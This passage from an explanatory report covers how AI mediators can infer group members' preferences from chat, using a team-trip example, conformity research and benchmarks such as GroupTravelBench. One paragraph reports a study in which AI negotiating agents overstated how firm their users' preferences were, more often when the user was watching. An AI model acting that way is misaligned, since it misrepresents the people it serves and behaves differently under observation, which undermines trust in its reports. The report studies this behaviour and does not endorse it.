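
That would still not be enough for Dev, who values 5 June at 0.5, 12 June at 0 and 19 June at 1. None of the permitted patterns has a dip in the middle, and even a mixture of them would put 12 June at or above the average of the other two dates, which is 0.75. However much Dev wrote, the system could not infer that the middle weekend is the one he wants to avoid unless somebody had added a pattern with such a dip.

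## Telling a concession from a change of preference

Suppose the four colleagues are choosing between June and November, and Ben has asked for November because he expects his sister to get married in June. After some discussion, he writes, "OK, let's do June." A system can record that Ben now accepts June, but his message doesn't show why, and at least five explanations fit it.

| Explanation | What changed | Does Ben still prefer November? |
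|---|---|---|
| He gave way to end the argument | The worst outcome he will accept | Yes, as much as before |
| Ana persuaded him that the place matters more than the date | How much the date counts for him | Yes, but much less |
| He learned that the wedding is in May | How good June is for him | Probably not |
| He traded June for the right to choose next year's date | What he gets in return | Yes |
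| His manager wanted June and he didn't like to object | What he is willing to say | Yes |

Ana's argument and the news about the wedding change Ben's preferences. In the other three cases he makes a concession, because he accepts a worse trip while wanting the same things as before.

A system that mistakes a concession for a preference change will probably suggest June again next year, and Ben will have to argue for November again. It will also assume he got what he wanted, so a group that tries to share sacrifices fairly will give him no credit for this one. A system that makes the opposite mistake would compensate him for something he no longer minds. One precaution is to store agreed compromises separately from preferences, as the travel-planning test GroupTravelBench does.

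### Public agreement and private acceptance

Why Ben agreed also affects how long his agreement is likely to last. *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, by the psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006), describes three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, people go along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In internalisation, they accept an idea because it fits their own values. Identification falls between the two, with people going along to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves.

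Kelman tested the difference in an experiment published in 1958, in which Black first-year college students each heard one of four recorded interviews about school segregation. One speaker seemed to have power over things the students needed, one seemed attractive, one seemed credible, and one seemed none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires under different conditions. The powerful speaker influenced the answers only when that speaker could observe them. The attractive speaker influenced them whenever the students had that speaker in mind, and the credible speaker influenced them even when neither was true.

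Pressure can increase public agreement while reducing private change. In an earlier experiment, Kelman played schoolchildren a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then asked them to write essays giving their own views. Children who had strong encouragement and an assured reward for supporting the message were the most likely to support it. But questionnaires before and after showed that children with more freedom changed their attitudes more. So the harder the others push Ben, the less can be inferred from his "OK" about what he wants.

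Kelman later applied these ideas to peace agreements. He proposed that a settlement based on the balance of power depends on continued surveillance, while one that addresses both sides' needs is more likely to last. His theory is about nations, but a similar problem could arise on a team trip if Ben agreed in front of his manager and cancelled a week later.

People who give the same answer in public can also hold different views in private. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked 123 male students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each sat with a group of other students whom Asch had told to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging the lines alone were right more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Macmillan's *Concept Practice*, a textbook exercise, more than two-thirds of the students went along with the group at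 least once, but those who could answer privately were almost always right.

Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some who had yielded thought the majority was probably right and tried to see the lines as the others did. Others still saw the lines clearly but found it unbearable to oppose the group openly. A system that read only their spoken answers could not tell these students apart. Judging lines has a right answer, though, so the experiment shows how people hide what they see rather than what they want.

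Like Dev's "fine", Ben's "OK" commits him even if he privately dislikes the outcome. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) analyses whole conversations in terms of such commitments, which need not match what the speaker believes. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a related idea, Robert Stalnaker's common ground, as what speakers mutually recognise as accepted in a conversation. A system should record Ben's commitment immediately, but it needs more evidence before it revises its estimate of his preferences.

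### The target-versus-weights test

Bargaining programs that lower their target as the rounds pass, such as the one in *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016), score every offer with the same utility function throughout. In this design, a participant accepts a deal when

**U(deal) ≥ target utility**

A concession lowers the target and leaves the weights alone. A preference change alters the weights, and so changes the utility of the deal itself. (It can also alter the values of the options, as the news about the wedding did.)

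Suppose Ben gives November, the hills and 180 euros a value of 1 each, and June and the coast a value of 0 each. The group proposes June in the hills for 180 euros.

| | Before | After a concession | After his weights for date and place swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for date, place, cost | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Utility of the proposal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Target utility | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
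| Ben's answer | No | Yes | Yes |

Ben gives the same answer in the last two columns, although the deal is worth twice as much to him in one as in the other. To tell the two cases apart, the system needs a choice that depends on his weights and not on his target.

Suppose the lodge in the hills then becomes unavailable, leaving the group with June at the coast. They can either move the trip to November or find another house in the hills. Each change would raise the value of one issue from 0 to 1 for Ben, so the two improvements are equal except for the weights. Under Luce's choice rule, the probability that Ben picks the date is

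**date weight ÷ (date weight + place weight)**

This is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 if his weights are unchanged and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 if they have swapped. He is therefore three times as likely to pick the date if he made a concession, so a system that began with even odds should now assign a probability of 0.75 to a concession.

One choice doesn't settle whether Ben conceded or changed his preference. If the system already thought a concession was 80 per cent likely, picking the date would raise that to 92 per cent, and picking the place would lower it only to 57 per cent. Starting from even odds, two independent choices of the date would raise the odds of a concession to 9 to 1. Asking the same question twice would not raise them that far, because Ben might repeat his first answer just to be consistent.

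The test also requires an accurate estimate of how Ben values the options. If he has learned that the wedding is in May and now likes June as much as November, moving to November would gain him nothing. He would pick the hills, and the system would wrongly infer that his weights had swapped.

A trade is also hard to recognise when part of it lies outside the trip being discussed. With Ben's original weights, every June trip is worth at most 0.4 to him and every November trip at least 0.6, so nothing else about this trip could fully make up for June. If he made a fair trade, he must have received something outside the trip, such as the choice of next year's date. A system that models only this year's trip would record a loss with no explanation.

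A person may also accept less because their alternatives have become worse. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) points out that methods for adapting to an opponent generally assume a fixed reservation value, even though market conditions can change during a negotiation. If Ben's friends cancelled their weekend plans with him, he might accept a trip he would have refused the day before. His weights would be the same, and nobody in the chat would have persuaded him.

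A participant may also have exaggerated the original demand. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), AI agents negotiating for users presented those users' preferences as firmer than they were in 17.35 per cent of runs with the user present and 2.92 per cent with the user absent. This exaggeration had little relation to how good a deal the agents got. If such an agent later softened its demand, it might be giving up only the exaggerated part, which would be neither a real concession nor a change in what the user wanted.

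### Signs in the conversation, and how they fail

Participants often leave other clues about why they agreed, but each clue has an innocent explanation that points the other way.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gives a reason, such as "June will be warmer" | He has changed his mind | He may be giving a polite reason for a concession |
| He asks for something in return | He still dislikes June | He may already prefer June and see a chance to gain something |
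| He asks for November again once an obstacle to it disappears | He wanted November all along | If he doesn't ask, he may just feel bound by his commitment or be tired of arguing |
| He tells the mediator privately that he would rather go in November | His public agreement was a concession | He may want the mediator to think he is making a sacrifice, or may not trust it enough to be honest |

A private answer is probably the most useful of these because it removes the audience, which is what mattered in Asch's experiment. Its value depends on Ben believing the mediator will keep it private. The target-versus-weights test has the same weakness if he has to answer in front of the manager who wanted June.

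Language-model agents can also hide their assigned preferences in public. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in each of 100 simulated discussions and gave 16 of them a private objection to a norm, such as working in the office five days a week. The agents stated their views privately, then spoke in front of the group. Depending on the model, the objectors went along with the norm in public 64 to 94 per cent of the time.

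These figures partly reflect the design. The scoring counted neutral statements as going along, and YS's prompts told objectors that they wanted to fit in and suggested that they were in the minority. Without those two instructions, the rates were still 52 to 92 per cent. Inviting disagreement did little to help. When a participant voiced serious concerns and asked if anyone else shared them, opposition rose substantially in at most 26 per cent of discussions for seven of the eight models.

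Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the effect of an audience from the effect of persuasion. They gave each of six models a private preference for displaying either an apple or a banana, told it that several colleagues preferred the other fruit, and asked it to vote. With four colleagues, four of the six models voted with them more often when the ballots carried names than when they were anonymous. The colleagues' opinions were the same either way, so the difference came from being identifiable. An agent that represents Ben might therefore agree to June in public even when Ben would have held out.

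### Conceding a point and conceding a demand

In an argument, "concession" can also mean accepting someone's point. If Ben writes, "You're right that June is warmer, but I still need November," he has conceded a point to Ana but has not changed his position on the date. If he writes, "Fine, June, though I still think it's a mistake," he has conceded the date without accepting any of her arguments. A system that looks only for conceding language could misread both messages.

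Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, define a concession as a sequence in which one person makes a point and another acknowledges that it is valid, then makes a contrasting point. The acknowledgement often prepares the listener for disagreement, so it would be a mistake to lower Ben's target because of the first half of the sentence.

Even people find these concessions hard to label. Five paid annotators judged each example, and their agreement was only fair (0.31 and 0.22 in two sets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An automatic method from 2018 scored an F1 of 46 per cent on the test set. Current language models would probably do better, but even a perfect detector would be identifying concessions in arguments rather than in bargaining.

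Warm language can also be mistaken for agreeing or giving way. Psychologists call language receptive when it shows a willingness to engage with another view, for example by hedging, acknowledging the other person's perspective or stressing areas of agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from agreeing or giving way. The researchers took comments that told people they were in the wrong in a personal conflict and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them more receptively. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, which are supposed to detect inappropriate deference.

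If Ben writes, "I can see why June suits everyone, and I'd hate to spoil it," a system could wrongly classify this as a concession, but he has only shown that he understands the others. The system should check for a change in what he proposes or will accept.

### Evidence from ChangeMyView

The largest public record of people changing their minds comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a delta, the symbol for change. Deltas are unusually good evidence because they come from the person whose mind changed, while most annotated conversations rely on the judgment of outside readers.

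A single message rarely leads someone to acknowledge a change of view. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, examined 46,046 posts on social and political issues and their 3.69 million comments. Post authors gave deltas, which acknowledge a change of view, to 38,165 comments, or about 1 in 97, although 44 per cent of the posts had at least one. Comments with a delta had 119 per cent higher odds of sharing knowledge than other comments, and 80 per cent higher odds of stressing similarity with the post's author.

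Researchers disagree about whether conceding a point helps to persuade the author. Freeborn and colleagues found that, of ten strategies used in replies, conceding and compromising had the strongest positive association with a delta. Musi and colleagues found almost no difference in the use of concessions between successful and unsuccessful comments. In their expert-labelled set, successful comments contained 43 per cent of the concessions (99 of 229) and 43 per cent of all uses of "but".

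Musi and colleagues looked for a specific acknowledgement followed by a contrast. Freeborn and colleagues used a broader category that included offering compromises and finding common ground, and had a language model do most of the labelling. Both studies measured concessions by the challengers, so neither shows how to recognise a concession by the person whose view is being challenged.

A delta doesn't separate the cases cleanly either. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish authors who abandon a view, modify it, or merely acknowledge good points, but any of them may award a delta. The researchers also note that deltas probably miss changes that are partial, private or delayed.

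A more basic limitation is that the forum's users don't have to reach a joint decision, so an author who remains unconvinced can keep the original opinion and withhold the delta. Ben and his colleagues have to choose one date, which gives him a reason to agree even when nobody has persuaded him. Deltas can help a system learn what persuasion looks like, but they provide few examples of people accepting an outcome they still dislike.

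### What language models can detect

Recent models are poor at predicting which replies change people's minds on the forum. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models a post and one reply, and asked whether the reply would change the poster's view. For each successful reply, they included an unsuccessful one to the same post, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. When the models played the poster, they were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed most with the posters, but its agreement score was only 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

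A mediator is an observer, and every model was more likely to predict that the author would not change when it was observing than when it played the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed about 76 per cent of the real changes as an observer, compared with 16 per cent when it played the author. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the authors, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

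These results suggest that a mediator shouldn't use the persuasiveness of Ana's argument to decide whether Ben changed his mind. They don't show how well a model would interpret "OK, let's do June", because the models tested never saw the author's response.

Reading the response can be much easier, at least when the speaker has no reason to hide anything. In *ToMAP* (2025), human experts read 100 conversations in which one language model tried to persuade another. They correctly identified the second model's final attitude on a five-point scale 78 per cent of the time. The experiment compared their answers with the attitude the model itself reported, and did not pressure the model to agree with a group.

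No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether language models can tell a concession from a preference change. The closest are *PersuasiveToM* (2025), which asks models about the desires, beliefs and intentions of people in persuasive conversations, and *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which uses a model's internal activity to find the point where persuasion succeeds or fails. Labelling rules can also hide the distinction. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) has its annotating model mark a person's desire as positive if their current message contains only positive expressions. Under that rule, Ben's "OK, let's do June" would probably get the same label whether Ana had persuaded him or worn him down.

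A direct test would need to compare what people accept in a discussion with what they privately say they want before and after it. Part of the necessary data already exists in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which links transcripts of small-group discussions to surveys participants completed before and after, but analyses changes for whole groups rather than individuals.

Such a test would also need to include people who really change their minds. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found in surveys that the most extreme opinions in each group moved closer together after discussion, whether or not participants had prepared with an AI system. A model that labelled every "OK" as a concession would misread people whose opinions had changed.

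## Measuring whether the inferred preferences are correct

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers have to compare a system's estimates with a substitute ground truth. The usual substitutes are payoffs assigned by the experimenter, participants' private answers, labels from outside readers, and the hidden instructions given to simulated users. Each has different weaknesses, so a score means little unless we know which one the researchers used.

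### Where the right answers come from

Inferred preferences are easiest to check when researchers assign the payoffs. In CaSiNo, the researchers gave the campsite negotiators their priorities. In the simulated car sales in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, each agent's private weights also determined its reservation value, so a similar test could score guesses about thresholds as well as priorities. But assigned preferences are not the participant's own. Someone told to put water first may still argue harder for food, and a system that ranked food first for that reason would be marked wrong. Fixed payoffs also can't test whether a system detects a change of mind.

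Participants can report their own preferences in private surveys. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people rated their opinions on a nine-point scale before and after a conversation with a language model. The researchers later compressed the scale to five points, which puts some neighbouring ratings in the same category and can hide small changes of opinion.

The way researchers ask also matters. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) asked each agent in its simulated discussions for a private answer in a separate request, because a language model that has just given a public answer tends to keep its private one consistent with it. People may do the same. If a survey asked Dev about 12 June right after he said "fine", he might just say "fine" again.

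Participants can also go back over their own conversation and label each turn. *AttuneBench* (2026) collected such labels from people who had talked with a language model, then scored other models against those labels. This gives a right answer for every stage of a conversation, not only the start and end. However, labelling every turn takes participants much more work, and the test covers emotions in one-to-one chats, not preferences in groups.

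Labels from outside readers are easier to collect but probably less accurate. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed, or "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post.

Human readers had an average F1 of 0.32 against the authors' own labels when they shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of these. The models averaged 0.40. Choosing among 28 labels is harder than judging whether a friend likes a restaurant, so these figures probably understate how well readers can identify preferences. Still, a model that infers preferences more accurately than the annotators will lose marks whenever it correctly disagrees with their labels.

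Agreement between readers doesn't solve this. In the same study, the models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, yet all of them were often wrong about the authors. *AgentGR* (2026), which simulates group decisions to make recommendations, had no true preferences to compare its profiles with. Its developers had GPT-4o rate the profiles for accuracy and other qualities, and two people rated a tenth of the same cases. The two sets of ratings agreed strongly, but this shows only that the profiles seemed plausible to outsiders.

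Simulated users come with an exact list of preferences, but the model playing the user may never reveal them or may depart from its instructions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested for both problems in conversations between an assistant and one simulated user. Two annotators read 112 sessions and judged whether someone who saw only the conversation could identify the hidden preference. They judged that this was possible in 99.3 per cent of sessions, and in a smaller sample they found no session in which the simulated user departed from its instructions. The first check is especially useful because it shows whether a wrong answer means the system made a mistake or the conversation lacked the information.

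### Scoring the estimates

Recall measures how much of the truth a system found, and precision measures how much of what it recorded is true:

**recall = true preferences recorded ÷ all true preferences**

**precision = true preferences recorded ÷ all preferences recorded**

F1 combines the two and is high only when both are. For an order of preference, a common score is Kendall's tau, which compares the options two at a time:

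**rank agreement = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs**

Rank correlation runs from 1 for a perfectly inferred order to −1 for a complete reversal. For estimated values such as utilities, the simplest score is the average size of the error.

Suppose a system describes Ana, Ben and Chloe perfectly, which is a generous assumption because nothing in the chat shows that Ben likes the hills. It takes Dev's "fine" to mean that he prefers 12 June, then the 19th, then the 5th. It is right about everything else, including that the date matters most to him.

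| Score | Ana, Ben and Chloe | Dev | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority identified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Favourite option on each issue (recall) | 100% | 67% | 92% |
| Rank agreement on dates, places and costs | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Error in the utility of 12 June, coast, 220 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Although the averages look good, the system would recommend 12 June, the date Dev most wants to avoid, and the group's total utility would be 0.46 lower than on the 19th. It would also have no reason to check with Dev, because it estimates his utility at 0.94.

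Averaging across people hides part of the failure, and averaging across issues hides more. Dev's own recall is 67 per cent when the date and the cost count equally, but it would be 40 per cent if the issues were weighted by their importance to him.

The choice of error measure can change which system looks better. A system that has no information about individuals could guess 0.71, the group's true average, for everybody. Its average error would be 0.185, higher than that of the system that misread Dev, but its mean squared error would be lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.09. Reporting the largest error for any one participant would expose the misreading more directly, since that error is 0.60 for the system that misread Dev and 0.37 for the one that guesses the average.

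Recall is also the same whether the system gives a wrong answer or leaves a blank, although a blank is much safer than a confident mistake. If the system had left Dev's favourite date blank, its recall would still be 92 per cent, but its precision would be 100 per cent instead of 92.

### Restaurant chats scored against experts

Lim and colleagues analysed 47 Japanese restaurant chats in which groups of friends were making a real decision, so the data resembles the trip chat more closely than most test data does. The researchers also compared the older GPT-4o's answers with the travel experts' labels, which shows where a better model helped.

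| What the model had to extract | GPT-4o (F1) | GPT-5 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which restaurant the group chose | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| How each person felt about each restaurant | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| How assertively each person made suggestions | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| How agreeably each person responded to others | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| The reasons behind each person's view | 0.37 | 0.38 |

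The figures above come from the paper's tables, which break the scores down by prompt. The paper's text gives different figures for GPT-5, 0.73 for people's feelings and about 0.44 for their reasons. The 0.73 is the same as GPT-4o's score, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The 0.44 matches neither model's average.

When a model gives each person exactly one label, precision and recall are equal, so F1 is the share of labels that are right. GPT-5 therefore classified 41 per cent of people correctly as agreeable, moderate or disagreeable. Random guessing would get 33 per cent right, and GPT-4o did worse than that.

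The 0.82 for people's feelings may overstate how well a model infers preferences. The chats mention 308 restaurants, or six to seven per group, so a group of four friends has about 26 entries, one for each person's feelings about each restaurant. Few people comment on every restaurant, so many entries are probably neutral, and a model could get those right without inferring much from the chat.

The score for reasons covers only cases where the experts found at least one reason, so it doesn't penalize the model for inventing a reason for someone who gave none. The model is likely to make this mistake with a quiet participant.

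GPT-5 consistently interpreted people's feelings as more positive than the experts did across the groups, most strongly in the five groups where it scored lowest on feelings. In those five, it read 13.5 per cent of neutral views as positive, compared with 9.7 per cent overall, and 8.3 per cent of negative views as neutral. It also labelled as agreeable 96.0 per cent of the responses that experts called moderate, and this figure seems to come from low-scoring groups too. Because these errors lean the same way, reading more messages would not cancel them out, and a mediator with this bias would keep overestimating agreement.

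Lim and colleagues describe the pattern as an optimism bias that makes people seem more cooperative. That description fits the responses better than the suggestions. In the five groups with the lowest scores for suggestions, GPT-5 classified 45.9 per cent of weak suggestions as moderate, which makes people seem pushier rather than more cooperative.

The bias also varied between models. Like GPT-5, GPT-4o overestimated how agreeably people responded, but it underestimated how assertive their suggestions were. It also misread positive feelings as neutral (8.5 per cent) slightly more often than neutral ones as positive (7.0 per cent). A correction designed for GPT-5 could therefore make another model's estimates worse.

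### GroupTravelBench

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could discover preferences by talking to a group. It includes 650 simulated trips for groups of two to six, such as couples, student roommates and families with grandparents. Each traveller has about 23 preferences at four levels: must, prefer, avoid and reject. For example, a particular museum might be a "must" and museums in general a "prefer".

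The test keeps three tables for each traveller: the true preferences, the preferences the model has inferred, and the true preferences after any compromises the traveller has accepted. The model sees only the conversation and must fill in the second table from it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the travellers. Each one's opening message revealed between one and three preferences. After that, travellers could not volunteer any, and normally spoke only when the model addressed them or somebody contradicted a strong preference. The main score for inference was recall. These are the results for five of the nine models:

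| Model | Preferences recovered | Average rounds of conversation | Compromises per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 8.9 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 4.3 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 18% | 0.5 | 0.31 |

No model other than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than 31 per cent. GPT-5.1 used the most rounds but recovered half as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so longer conversations were not enough. Cheng and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead to more active questioning. It may also have understood the answers better because a model from the same family played the travellers. Having a different model play them would test this.

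The score combines two abilities, asking for preferences and understanding the replies. A model that understood the opening messages perfectly but asked nothing would recover only about 4 to 13 per cent. To measure understanding separately, researchers could count only the preferences that each traveller had actually revealed, using a check like the one in *Why Bother Me Again?*

The models recovered a smaller share of preferences in larger groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 76 per cent in groups of two and 57 per cent in groups of six, while the other models fell to about 25 per cent. Because the score pools all the travellers in a group, 57 per cent could equally mean that the model recovered just over half of each traveller's preferences or that it recovered all the preferences of three travellers and only 14 per cent of those of the other three.

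The final plans were also less even in larger groups. Cheng and colleagues divided the lowest utility among the travellers by the highest, and this ratio fell from about 75 per cent in groups of two to about 35 per cent in groups of six. Part of that fall is expected, because the gap between the extremes tends to widen as a group grows, even if the planning is no worse.

### Scoring against the compromise

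Cheng and colleagues compared each model's table with the one that includes accepted compromises. Suppose Ben wants to travel in November but agrees to June when the model asks him to compromise. The correct entry is then June, so a model that records "Ben wants June" gets full marks and one that still records November loses a mark.

The test therefore doesn't measure whether the model can still identify what Ben originally wanted. A model that mistook every concession for a change of mind could get a perfect score. Since the test already stores the original preferences, researchers could ask each model for two tables, one of what people want and one of what they have accepted, and score them separately.

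This choice probably had little effect on the published results. A trip has about 97 preferences, and even DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained only 0.65 compromises per trip. If each compromise changed one entry, the two tables would differ in fewer than 1 per cent of entries. For the same reason, a recall of 64 per cent gives almost no information about how well the model follows compromises.

Recall ignores invented preferences, so a model can also raise its score by filling in more of the table. If a model guessed that every traveller wanted to see the most famous sights, it would recover some true preferences. The wrong guesses would lower its precision but not its recall.

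### Newer models on real group chats

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer models with a different kind of test. The study collected 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats that included an AI assistant, and tested 14 set-ups with models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some questions were about what members had said, and others were requests for help that depended on it, such as drafting a plan for the group.

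In one chat, nine people planned to leave on 1 May, then moved the departure to 30 April to avoid the crowds, which cost each of them about 50 yuan more. The assistant then had to write a reminder about tickets and costs. A good reply used the new date, covered all nine travellers and included one traveller's preference for a window seat.

The best memory system was better at recalling what people had said than the same underlying model given the whole chat (0.621 versus 0.570), but much worse at using that information (0.247 versus 0.431). The model given the whole chat scored 0.505 for use when a request depended on a single fact, but 0.303 when an earlier fact conflicted with a later one. A system could therefore infer everyone's preferences correctly and still give the group poor advice, so a full evaluation has to examine the recommendation too.

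The ground truth here is unusually reliable because every required fact has to match the exact words of a message. Three annotators checked 120 of the questions, and a majority judged 95.8 per cent of them valid. But requiring an exact match limits the test to what somebody wrote. It could check whether a system can retrieve Chloe's wish to stay near 200 euros, but not whether it can infer that 12 June is probably a bad day for Dev.

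### Replacing people's words with random text

A system can also score well by guessing what most people would want. One way to detect this is to replace the participants' words with random text and see how far the score drops. If the score barely drops, the system wasn't learning much from what they said.

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) used this control with 1,100 people. A chatbot asked each person about a topic such as music or banking and then presented an unrelated choice, for example between two teaching jobs. Language models predicted the choice from the person's demographic details and the conversation. GPT-4.1 did best, with a precision of 0.685, while GPT-5 reached 0.615. When random text replaced the participants' answers, precision dropped only slightly.

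The researchers' companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), shows how misleading a result can be without this control. In its study of 1,648 people and six choices, adding the conversation raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47 to 63 per cent when people chose between public transport and a car, and from 62 to 76 per cent when they chose between two investments. Replacing people's answers with random text again made almost no difference to accuracy, so the improvement must have come mostly from the chatbot's side of the conversation rather than from what people said.

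A simple rule that ignores everything people said predicts their investment choices as well as GPT-4.1 does. The rule assumes that people will keep whichever investment they already hold, and will choose the moderate-risk one if they hold neither. According to Pilli and Nallur's published counts, it would have been right for 249 of 327 people, or 76 per cent, although it was devised with hindsight.

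Pilli and Nallur deliberately kept the conversation unrelated to the choice, so someone's taste in music could reveal very little about which job they would take. These experiments therefore don't show that language models ignore what people say in a negotiation. In a conversation about the decision itself, what people say should matter much more, and the same control would measure how much more.

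The trip chat shows why a test of preferences needs such a baseline. A system given only the options could guess that everyone's favourites are the beach and the lowest price. It would be right about the place for three colleagues and about the price for all four, which is 7 of the 12 favourite options, or 58 per cent. A score of 92 per cent is therefore only 34 points better than guessing without reading any messages.

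The control also works on one participant at a time. Replacing Chloe's messages with random text should make the system much less certain about her budget. Replacing Dev's "fine" should change very little, because he could have typed it no matter which date he preferred. If the system is confident in both versions that he prefers 12 June, that confidence didn't come from anything he said.

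## Why those who talk most can count for too much

A participant's speaking share is their fraction of the turns or words in a conversation. Ana sends half the messages in the trip chat and writes 65 per cent of the words. A system should therefore be able to infer more about her than about Ben, Chloe or Dev, and that isn't unfair. But it may become overconfident about how strongly she cares about the coast because she keeps mentioning it, or it may treat her view as the group's because most of the text expresses that view.

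A system can get everyone's preferences right and still make a poor recommendation if it treats the most talkative person's view as the group's. For example, it might know what each colleague thinks of a 220-euro trip to the coast, but weight their opinions by how much each of them wrote.

| How much each person counts | Average utility of 12 June | Average utility of 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.71 | 0.83 |
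| By number of messages | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| By number of words | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Weighting people by their word counts reverses the choice, because Dev's single word gives him less than 1 per cent of the weight. Few designers would choose this formula on purpose, but a system that judges what a group wants by the share of sentences in favour does nearly the same thing. Ana wrote every message that mentions the place, and all of them lean towards the coast, so such a system would report unanimous support for the coast and miss Ben's preference for the hills.

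The measure of speaking share also matters. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) describes a meeting assistant that flagged whoever spoke the most, even in a well-balanced meeting, and anyone else who spoke more than twice the average. Ana wrote 2.6 times the average number of words but sent exactly twice the average number of messages, so she would exceed that limit by word count but not by message count.

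### Counting one opinion five times

Suppose someone who cares most about the place is three times as likely to say something like "I'd love the coast" as someone who does not. Luce's rule gave the same ratio for Ben's remark about the date. If the odds start even, one such statement from Ana raises them to 3 to 1 that the place matters most to her. If she makes five and the system treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by three each time and reaches 243 to 1. Its estimate rises from 75 per cent after the first statement to 99.6 per cent after the fifth, although the last four add little information.

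The extra confidence makes the estimate too hard to correct when better evidence arrives. Suppose Ana then offers a trade that is ten times as likely to come from someone who does not put the place first as from someone who does. Odds of 3 to 1 that she puts the place first would fall to 0.3 to 1, or 23 per cent, but odds of 243 to 1 would fall only to 24 to 1, or 96 per cent.

A repeated statement is usually worth something, since a person who says a thing twice is less likely to have misspoken. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how much several related reports are worth:

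**equivalent number of independent statements = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)**

Here *k* is the number of statements, and the correlation measures how far their errors go together. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide to remarks in a chat. For Ana's five statements it gives:

| Correlation between statements | Equivalent independent statements | Odds that the place comes first |
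|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.0 | 243 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 3 to 1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, even a hundred statements would be worth fewer than two.

Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this adjustment. They wrote 2,976 artificial problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that made three reports each. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt explained how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. When a source's three reports were effectively copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 reports instead of one. At the intermediate levels of dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight, while GPT-6 Luna gave them too little. Only the two accurate models reasoned before answering, which may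 explain part of the difference.

In a real chat, nobody tells the system how closely Ana's messages depend on one another. Models may also respond unevenly to repetition. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion changed some answers at once, some only after several repeats and some not at all, and that the effect had a limit. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that whether repetition makes a statement seem truer depends on the model. So although a program that multiplies every message into its estimate would produce the 243 to 1, a language model that reads the whole chat at once may be much less extreme.

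### One voice heard as several

One person's repetition also affects how human readers view a group. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) asked 177 students to read comments about preserving open space from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some students read one supportive comment from a man called Jim, some read three from Jim, and some read three from three different people. The students then rated the group's support from 1 to 7.

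| What the students read | Estimated support in the focus group | Estimated share of all homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from Jim | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from Jim | 5.43 | 66% |
| The same three comments from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

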